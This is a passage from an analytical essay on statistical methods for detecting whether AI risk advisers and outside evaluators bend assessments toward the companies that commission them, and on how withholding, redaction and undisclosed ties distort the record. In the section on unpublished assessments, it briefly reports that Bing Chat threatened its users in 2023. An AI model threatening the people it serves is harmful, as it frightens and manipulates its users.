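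None of these methods works if the clusters overlap. METR has examined models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so an analyst who treated its judgements for the four companies as independent would count one organisation's habits four times. When several methods rest on plausible assumptions, Alvarez and colleagues suggest that researchers can report them all and rely on the largest p-value. This limits false positives if at least one method is valid, but it can make real effects hard to detect.

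### Partial pooling

A researcher who wants an estimate for each adviser can improve it with information about the others. Partial pooling moves every adviser's estimate toward the group's average, and moves the noisiest estimates the most. If the advisers' true values of β have a mean of μ and a standard deviation of τ, and one adviser's estimate *b* has a standard error of *s*, the pooled estimate is

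μ + [τ²/(τ² + s²)] × (b − μ)

Suppose an adviser's estimated β is 0.4, with a standard error of 0.3, and the group has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The term in square brackets is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.09) = 0.1, so the pooled estimate is 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.13. If the true values follow a bell curve, any adviser has a 16% chance of a β above 0.2 before we see an estimate. This adviser's estimate of 0.4 raises that chance only to about 23%. These figures depend heavily on τ, which is hard to estimate from a few advisers. If τ were 0.3 instead of 0.1, the pooled estimate would be 0.25.

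Critics of pooling reply that it can hide a real offender. Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme for older people, used it to rate hospitals by their death rates after heart attacks. The method moved small hospitals' rates close to the national average. *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization* (2015) argues that this result was largely built into the model, which predicts that any hospital with little data is average. Other research has generally found higher death rates at hospitals that treat few patients. According to Chicago Booth's *How Health-Insurance Subsidies Can Help Patients and Hospitals*, researchers who examined the records of 377,615 patients at 4,289 hospitals found that the ratings were least accurate for the smallest hospitals. An adviser who makes few checkable forecasts would likewise look average, whether or not they had bent their assessments.

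One remedy is to move each estimate toward the average of a more similar group. Glance, Thirukumaran and colleagues (2020), in *Improving the Accuracy of Hospital Report Cards*, note that an expert panel recommended that Medicare consider this, so that it would not rate small hospitals that perform poorly as average. A researcher could do the same for advisers who get all their income from one principal. If such advisers had an average β of 0.3, again with a standard deviation of 0.1, the estimate of 0.4 would become 0.31 instead of 0.13. But the adviser's own record would be the same, and nearly all of the difference would come from how others in the same position had behaved. The higher estimate may be a good reason to examine the adviser's work more closely, but it is a poor basis for an accusation.

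Pooling also misleads when a few advisers bend a lot and the rest barely bend. Suppose 95% of advisers have a β of 0.1 and 5% have a β of 0.8. An adviser whose estimate is 0.8, with a standard error of 0.3, has a 44% chance of being one of the 5%. The pooling formula, which is designed for βs that follow a bell curve, would give this adviser a β of 0.27, which no adviser in the group has. Critics are right that pooling can hide an offender in such a group, but even the correct calculation leaves a 56% chance that this adviser is one of the 95%.

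### False accusations

Suppose 20 out of 100 advisers bend, and a researcher tests each one with 50% power and a 5% false-positive rate. The test will flag 10 of the 20 who bend and 4 of the 80 who don't. Of the 14 advisers it flags, 4 are innocent, or 29%. The figure rises when the test is weaker or bending is rarer:

| Share of advisers who bend | Power | Share of flagged advisers who are innocent |
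|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 29% |
| 20% | 25% | 44% |
| 20% | 10% | 67% |
| 5% | 50% | 66% |

Lowering the false-positive rate to 1% would reduce the 29% to about 14%, but the test would then miss about three quarters of the advisers who bend, up from half. The danger also grows if the researcher tests many people and reports only the most suspicious results. Among 20 advisers who never bend, there is a 64% chance that tests at the 5% level will wrongly flag at least one.

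Researchers have identified individual offenders in other fields, but with far more data. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent more than 83,000 fictitious job applications to 108 companies, randomly giving the applicants distinctively Black or white names. Using a method that limits the expected share of false findings to 5%, they identified 23 companies that discriminated against Black applicants. Ridgeway and MacDonald (2009), in *Doubly Robust Internal Benchmarking and False Discovery Rates for Detecting Racial Bias*, analysed 500,000 police stops in New York and flagged 15 of nearly 3,000 officers for stopping unusually many Black and Hispanic people. Judging individual teachers by their students' test scores is less reliable. *What Are Error Rates for Classifying Teacher and School Performance* estimates that comparing a teacher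 with the average has an error rate of about 35% with one year of data and 25% with three.

The employers were hard to rank even with up to 1,000 applications per company. Kline, Rose and Walters (2023) graded 97 of them in *A Discrimination Report Card*, ranking one company below another only if it was at least 80% likely to discriminate more. This produced just three grades. Under this rule, two advisers from the group in the pooling example, with estimates of 0.4 and 0.1 and standard errors of 0.3, would get the same grade, because the first is only about 59% likely to bend more than the second.

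Courts have sent innocent people to prison on weak statistical evidence. *Statistical issues in Serial Killer Nurse cases* (Gill, Fenton and colleagues, 2021) discusses Lucia de Berk, a Dutch nurse arrested in 2001 on suspicion of murdering patients. One court sentenced her to life in prison, and another declared her innocent in 2010. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022) explains that investigators in such cases must ask whether there was a crime, as well as who committed it. Similarly, an unusual run of reassuring reports from risk advisers may reflect honest deference or good inside information, without any adviser having done anything wrong.

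In Leiden University's *‘In a normal murder case, you actually have a body’* (2023), Gill warned that investigators who see a suspicious cluster of deaths may assume there is a murderer and focus on evidence that fits that assumption. A researcher who becomes suspicious of an adviser after reading some reports should therefore test that suspicion on other reports.

### Exaggerated estimates

An underpowered study that finds bending will usually overstate it. Suppose the true β is 0.25 and the standard error is 0.2. A positive estimate must then exceed 0.39 to be statistically significant, which is more than one and a half times the true value. Estimates above that threshold will average about 0.51, twice the true value. A follow-up study planned to have 80% power assuming an effect of 0.51 would be far too small. Its actual power would be about 28%, so it would probably find nothing, and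 readers might wrongly conclude that the advisers had never bent.

The exaggeration grows as power falls. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) calculates that significant estimates are about 2.9 times too large on average when power is 13%. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) reports a simulation by Gelman and Carlin in which significant estimates at 6% power are 9.7 times too large and 24% have the wrong sign. An estimate with the wrong sign would suggest that advisers move away from their principals' views when they actually bend toward them.

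A stricter significance threshold protects innocent advisers but makes the exaggeration worse, as *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020) points out. In the example, a positive estimate would have to exceed 0.52 to be significant at the 1% level. Researchers can reduce the problem by publishing every estimate, significant or not, and by pooling the estimates before interpreting them. Readers can also treat a striking result from a small sample as probably too large, though *A reckless guide to P-values* (2019) notes that any particular result may still be close to the truth. The study that linked central bank researchers' promotions to their findings deserves this caution because it followed only 27 people.

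### Analytical choices and preregistration

A researcher studying bending could reasonably measure forecasts in percentage points or log-odds, use any of three expert panels as a benchmark, and start the analysis at any of four dates, which makes 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 possible analyses. If no adviser bends and the results are independent, there is a 71% chance that at least one analysis will be significant at the 5% level. The analyses share much of their data, so the real chance is lower, but it is still well above 5%. Even an honest researcher can report a false result, because it's easy to find good reasons for a benchmark after seeing that it produces a clear result.

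Scoring texts with a language model adds more choices. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, used 18 models to repeat 37 text-labelling tasks from published social science studies. By choosing among the models and a few wordings of the prompt, a researcher could have obtained a significant result for 94.4% of hypotheses that had no true effect, and reversed the direction of 68.3% of real effects. Even with the best models in the study, a researcher who made reasonable choices of model and prompt in good faith would have reached a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time. Classifying political ideology, which resembles scoring alarm about AI, was among the least reliable tasks.

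Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but the errors were most common when p-values were close to 0.05, which is the lowest one-sided p-value a study can get if it labels three of six principals alarmed and three dismissive. With 100 human labels and no model labels, the false-positive rate was around 10%, compared with 30–40% when researchers combined human and model labels without a statistical correction. Baumann and colleagues recommend choosing the model and prompt in advance and reporting every combination tried.

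Preregistration means publishing a dated plan for the analysis before seeing the data. For a study of bending, the plan should specify the advisers, questions, scale, benchmark, period and statistical test, and how the researcher will measure the principals' views. It should also state which direction counts as bending. With three alarmed and three dismissive principals, the smallest possible p-value is 0.05 for a one-sided test and 0.10 for a two-sided test. A researcher who chooses the direction after seeing which way the reports lean is in effect running the two-sided test.

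Preregistration stops researchers from choosing an analysis because of its result, and lets readers see whether the researchers departed from their plan. It can't make up for having only six principals, correct a poor benchmark or distinguish bending from sorting. It is also less convincing for existing records, because a researcher who has read AI companies' published risk reports may already know which analysis would show bending. Researchers can preregister a study of future reports, or ask a colleague to hide which principal received each report until the method is fixed.

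If nobody can justify one choice over the others, the researcher can run all 24 analyses and average their slopes, then do the same for every possible assignment of the principals' labels. The resulting p-value accounts for all the choices, although with three alarmed and three dismissive principals it still can't be below 0.05.

### Claims about groups, rules and individuals

A small study can support a claim about a group when it can't support one about any member. Suppose 12 advisers each have an estimated β with a standard error of 0.3, and their true values have a standard deviation of 0.1. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the group's average is

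√(0.3² + 0.1²)/√12 ≈ 0.09

An average of 0.25 would be good evidence that the group bends, even if no adviser's own estimate differed significantly from zero. But if the researcher uses the same benchmark for all 12 advisers, a mistake in it doesn't average out.

Claims about an institution's rules can be stronger still, because researchers can test a rule many times within one institution. Suppose an AI company commissions 40 assessments. For 20 of them, chosen at random, an outside committee decides whether to hire the evaluator again, and for the other 20 the company decides. There are about 138 billion ways to choose the 20, so the number of assignments no longer limits the p-value. If assessments are closer to the company's view when the company decides, researchers can attribute the difference to the rule without knowing any evaluator's honest estimate. The finding would apply to that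 company and its evaluators, and researchers would have to repeat the test elsewhere to learn whether it holds more widely.

Claims about one named person require much more data. To detect a true β of 0.4 with 80% power, a researcher needs a standard error of about 0.14. If an adviser's estimate has a standard error of 0.3, reaching 0.14 would take more than four times as many independent cases. Checking forecasts against outcomes can take hundreds of questions, and few AI risk advisers have a record that long under one principal. A researcher with 50 correlated forecasts may have reason to ask the adviser for an explanation, but not to name the adviser publicly.

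## Edited, withheld and unrecorded assessments

Principals often decide which assessments to publish, when to publish them and what to cut from them beforehand. The published record can therefore lean toward a principal's view even if every adviser reported honestly.

### Withholding, delay and the choice of questions

Suppose nine advisers honestly estimate the risk from an AI model at 10%, 15%, 20% and so on up to 50%, for an average of 30%. The principal believes the risk is 10% and withholds the three least welcome reports, those of 40%, 45% and 50%. The six published reports average 22.5%. An analyst who compared the averages would calculate a β of 7.5/20 ≈ 0.38, although every adviser's β is zero. A principal who believes the risk is 50% and withholds the three lowest reports would raise the average to 37.5%, and the analyst would calculate the same β. If estimates follow a bell curve,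 withholding a third of them in this way moves the average by about 0.55 standard deviations, so the shift is larger when honest advisers disagree more.

Later outcomes may not reveal the withholding. If all nine advisers assessed the same model and its true risk is 30%, the published forecasts are too low on average, and enough outcomes from similar models would show this. But if each adviser assessed a different model, and the models' true risks range from 10% to 50% as forecast, the six published forecasts are all accurate. They would pass any calibration test while making the company's models look safer as a group than they are.

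An outsider who knows how many reports the principal commissioned can calculate how far the missing ones could move the average. The three withheld reports must average between 0% and 100%, so the average of all nine is between 15% and 48%. That range is wide, but it shows why a reader shouldn't rely on 22.5%, the average of the other six.

Delaying reports has a similar effect for a while. Suppose that each month a principal receives two welcome reports averaging 22.5% and one unwelcome report of 45%, and publishes the unwelcome one six months late. The true average is 30%, but the published average is 22.5% for the first six months and 27% after a year, by which time the principal may have released the model.

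Principals can also influence the record by choosing the questions. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of OpenAI's four outside assessments examines whether the company follows its own safety practices. OpenAI asked METR to look for misbehaviour in its largest reinforcement-learning run, and acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey. Even if METR answers honestly, its assessment will cover only the narrower question.

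Sometimes a company publishes no assessment at all. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) give the example of Microsoft's Bing Chat, a browsing assistant that sometimes threatened its users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes. Casper et al. also argue that researchers neglect some harms of AI because those harms are hard to measure, which can skew the evidence unintentionally.

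### The dispute over OpenAI's economic research

In December 2025, WIRED cited four sources who said OpenAI had grown guarded about its economists' negative findings. Tom Cunningham, who had left that September, wrote in a farewell message that the economic research team was torn between serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. At least one other team member had also left. Gizmodo adds that the team's head, the economist Aaron Chatterji, reportedly answered to Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer. A year earlier, Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, said he was leaving because constraints on publishing had become too much.

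OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the team's scope, according to CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025). Futurism's *Closed Book* reports that shortly after Cunningham left, the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, sent a memo about the need to build solutions.

The two accounts are partly compatible. If a team with ten studies of job losses adds ten studies of productivity, the share of its work on job losses falls to half without anyone suppressing anything. OpenAI does publish on the subject. *The AI jobs transition framework* warns against both understating AI's long-run impact and overstating immediate disruption, and the company's economic research team lists layoffs among its topics in *The “How” and “Why”*. These documents are evidence against a blanket ban on the topic, but they don't answer the allegation, which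 concerned findings that the company was reluctant to release.

OpenAI's internal records could largely settle whether a study's findings affected its publication. A researcher would need a list of the projects the team began, the main finding in each draft, the reviewers' comments, and the date and reason for every decision not to publish. Suppose the team published 16 of 20 finished studies with welcome findings and eight of 20 with unwelcome findings. If the findings made no difference to publication, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur about 2% of the time. The studies with unwelcome findings might still have been worse. To check, outside economists could rate the methods in all 40 drafts with the results removed, and the researcher could compare publication rates among studies of similar quality.

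Outsiders will soon be able to make a rougher check on some newer work. In June 2026 OpenAI launched the Economic Research Exchange, which funds outside economists (OpenAI, 2026). Under its request for proposals (OpenAI, 2026), each project gets $25,000 plus $7,500 a month for a research assistant or contractor. The researchers design and analyse their projects independently, but they share intermediate findings with the company and must coordinate publication through an "agreed OpenAI review path". The required written output can be a memo, so a project could meet its obligations without a public paper.

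OpenAI has published the names of the first cohort in a list of 14 entries. It planned to choose the cohort by the end of July 2026, and the longest projects should take a year, so from late 2027 anyone can count how many projects have led to public papers. A missing paper would be weak evidence of suppression, because economists abandon projects for many reasons and often take years to publish. A fairer test would compare these projects with others that the same economists started at the same time with funding from elsewhere.

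### What outside evaluators can publish

Evaluators who work inside AI companies negotiate what they can say afterwards. Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, though Anthropic became more open as talks went on. Anthropic then gave six METR employees roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, and agreed that it could not veto their findings. The company can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

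OpenAI's terms differ by assessor. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. The table compares these two agreements with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redactions | Anthropic can require them in narrow categories | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request them for intellectual property and other non-public information |
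| Other limits | No access to customer data or legally privileged information, and usually none to model architecture | No publishing of what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently | No publishing of results on internal-only models |
| What the evaluator can reveal about the limits | That it disagrees with a redaction, but not the redacted content | How redactions affect its conclusions, and when OpenAI declines to confirm something | Which access requests OpenAI declined, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

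OpenAI's other two assessors have looser descriptions of their work. METR can set its own priorities within the training run OpenAI selected. Goodfire will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers and publish some of what it learns.

Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes from this work, so an outsider can reasonably treat the published findings as complete, apart from redactions and anything METR itself leaves out. But evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need the company's approval to publish. If their approved reviews were more favourable than METR's, selective approval could explain the difference, but so could the different risks they study.

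Outsiders can count redactions and objections, but they can't tell which conclusions the missing passages supported. In November 2026 METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities about twice as fast as a year earlier. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic's redactions limited the more detailed estimates METR could give. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote "We redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up too.

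Even the main finding is hard to classify as welcome or unwelcome. It was awkward for a company whose chief executive had just called for a slower pace, but it also supported his warning that AI was advancing dangerously fast. McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Without a dated statement of what Anthropic's leaders believed before METR began, nobody can say whether the report moved toward their view.

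Transluce's terms allow a more precise measurement in principle. Its complete, unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so a researcher with the committee's cooperation could compare them with the public report. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a more serious limit, because it always removes the same subject. If those models behave worse than the released ones, the public report will be too reassuring even if every sentence in it is accurate.

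Apollo's rule on conversations could tilt its report in a less obvious way. Suppose employees tell Apollo six alarming things and six reassuring ones, none of which it can verify independently. If OpenAI confirms all six reassuring statements but only three of the alarming ones, the published evidence will contain twice as many reassuring statements as alarming ones. Apollo can say that OpenAI declined to confirm three statements, but readers can't correct for the tilt unless they also learn that those statements were alarming. OpenAI told NPR that it expects to deepen these relationships over time and that no standards exist yet for such evaluations.

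OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication, under the protocols in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but less so for an estimate of overall risk. If assessors stated when they delivered each report as well as when it was published, outsiders could check whether unwelcome reports were delayed longer.

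METR has already published more of this history than most evaluators do. After revising its review of Anthropic's February 2026 argument about automated research, METR released both versions, each with an appendix describing the differences. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also lists the non-public evidence behind it, including five passages missing from Anthropic's public report and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR stated that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to the conclusions of its report on four developers' internal models. Readers have to trust METR on this, but the statement is specific enough for anyone who later sees the redacted material to check.

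### Disclosure of ties

A researcher who compares affiliated and independent experts has to know who is affiliated. Casper and colleagues examined *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, an article that argued governments should demand strong evidence of a risk before adopting policies that are hard to reverse. Five of its 17 authors, including a Meta vice president and co-founders of several AI companies, had industry ties that the article didn't disclose. In October 2024 the article gained a note saying that some authors had unlisted affiliations, but the note didn't name them.

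These ties don't show that the five bent their views, since the other 12 authors signed the same argument. But a study that relies on disclosures can miss some bending when ties go undisclosed. Suppose independent experts put some risk at 30% and industry-affiliated experts put it at 20%. If five of the 17 people on a panel counted as independent are affiliated with industry, the panel averages about 27%, and the measured gap shrinks from 10 points to 7.

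Ties can also push assessments toward alarm. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks ways to make AI more secure, drawing on interviews with leaders in industry, government and civil society. Three of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers, and two of them own part of the company. Their disclosure statement names the recommendations that could expand Irregular's market. One of these, specifications for top-tier security testing, ranked second for cost-effectiveness.

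The statement also explains that Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop, so their interests could have influenced the ranking without anyone changing a score. RAND, the research organisation that employs several of the other authors, gave its peer reviewers the full disclosure before they started. It asked them whether the method could systematically favour the authors with conflicts of interest and whether the evidence supported the recommendations. This is much better than only listing employers, because it directs the reviewers to where bias could enter. RAND could make the procedure more useful to later researchers by publishing the reviewers' answers alongside the paper.

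Some relevant ties are harder to classify. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, now one of its assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire may be unusually independent, or it may still hope for a better offer. Critics have ties as well. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the assessors' staff and chooses which employees they can speak to. It also discloses that the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

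### The minimum record

A later study could separate an adviser's bending from a principal's editing if someone kept five things:

- the adviser's private forecast, dated and sealed before the principal comments on the work
- the principal's own position on the same question, filed before the adviser reports
- the first draft that the principal saw
- the published version, with its date and a reason for each substantive change
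- a register of all the assessments the principal commissioned, including those it never published

With these, a researcher can calculate the drift from draft to publication in the same way as β:

drift = (published − draft)/(P − draft)

Suppose the adviser privately believes 30%, the principal believes 10%, the draft says 27% and the published report says 25%. The adviser moved 3 of the 20 points toward the principal before submitting the draft, for a β of 0.15. The editing then moved the report 2 of the remaining 17 points, for a drift of 0.12. The two stages combine to give

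1 − (1 − 0.15) × (1 − 0.12) ≈ 0.25

which is what a researcher would calculate from the private forecast and the published report alone. The extra record shows that somewhat more than half of the movement happened before the principal had read a word. Reforming the editing process would therefore solve less than half of the problem.

If new evidence arrives between the draft and publication, the adviser should file a second private forecast. If that forecast has also fallen by 2 points, the new evidence is enough to explain the change from 27% to 25%. If a report contains no probabilities, the researcher can score the text of both versions. To separate the effect of redaction from that of rewriting, the researcher scores the draft, the draft without the passages the principal removed, and the published version. The difference between the first two scores comes from redaction, and the difference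 between the last two comes from rewriting.

Drift doesn't prove that the principal demanded anything improper, since reviewers are supposed to catch mistakes. But even valid corrections can tilt a report. Suppose a draft contains ten mistakes that overstate the risk and ten that understate it, each by half a point, so they cancel out. A dismissive company notices eight overstatements and two understatements, and the adviser corrects all ten. The remaining two overstatements and eight understatements make the published estimate three points too low, even though the recorded reason for every change is sound. The adviser could reduce this problem by also sending the draft to an alarmed reader or one with no stake in the answer.

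### The cost to candour

Advisers who know that someone will keep their drafts may write them less candidly. In the example, the adviser might put 25% in the draft instead of 27%, leaving nothing for the principal to edit. The drift would fall to zero while the published report stayed the same. A researcher who compared only the drafts with the published versions would conclude that keeping drafts had solved the problem. The private forecast guards against this error, but only if advisers trust that it will stay private.

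There is little evidence on the size of this effect. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration, and thezvi suggests that this could discourage other employees from talking to assessors. That is one commentator's inference about conversations, and nobody has measured the effect on written drafts. OpenAI's rules could also discourage employees. Boise State Public Radio reported that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, Apollo has to inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

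A few precautions would reduce the drawbacks. The private forecast can be a number and a date, with no explanation that might embarrass its author. An outside archive, such as a university's, could hold the forecasts and drafts for several years and release only group averages. Advisers could keep their working notes to themselves, since the calculation requires only the version that the principal saw. Because of the delay, the record can't help anyone who has to decide now whether to trust a report.

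A company that commissions many assessments could also measure how much less candid advisers are when their drafts are archived. It could tell a randomly chosen half of its advisers that an archive will keep their drafts, then have readers who don't know which advisers were told count the specific criticisms in each draft. If the archived drafts contained far fewer criticisms, the company would do better to stop requiring that drafts be archived and keep the other requirements. It should keep the register of commissioned work in any case. The register contains only titles, dates and names, so it gives advisers little reason to hold back, and it is the only listed item that would reveal an unpublished report.
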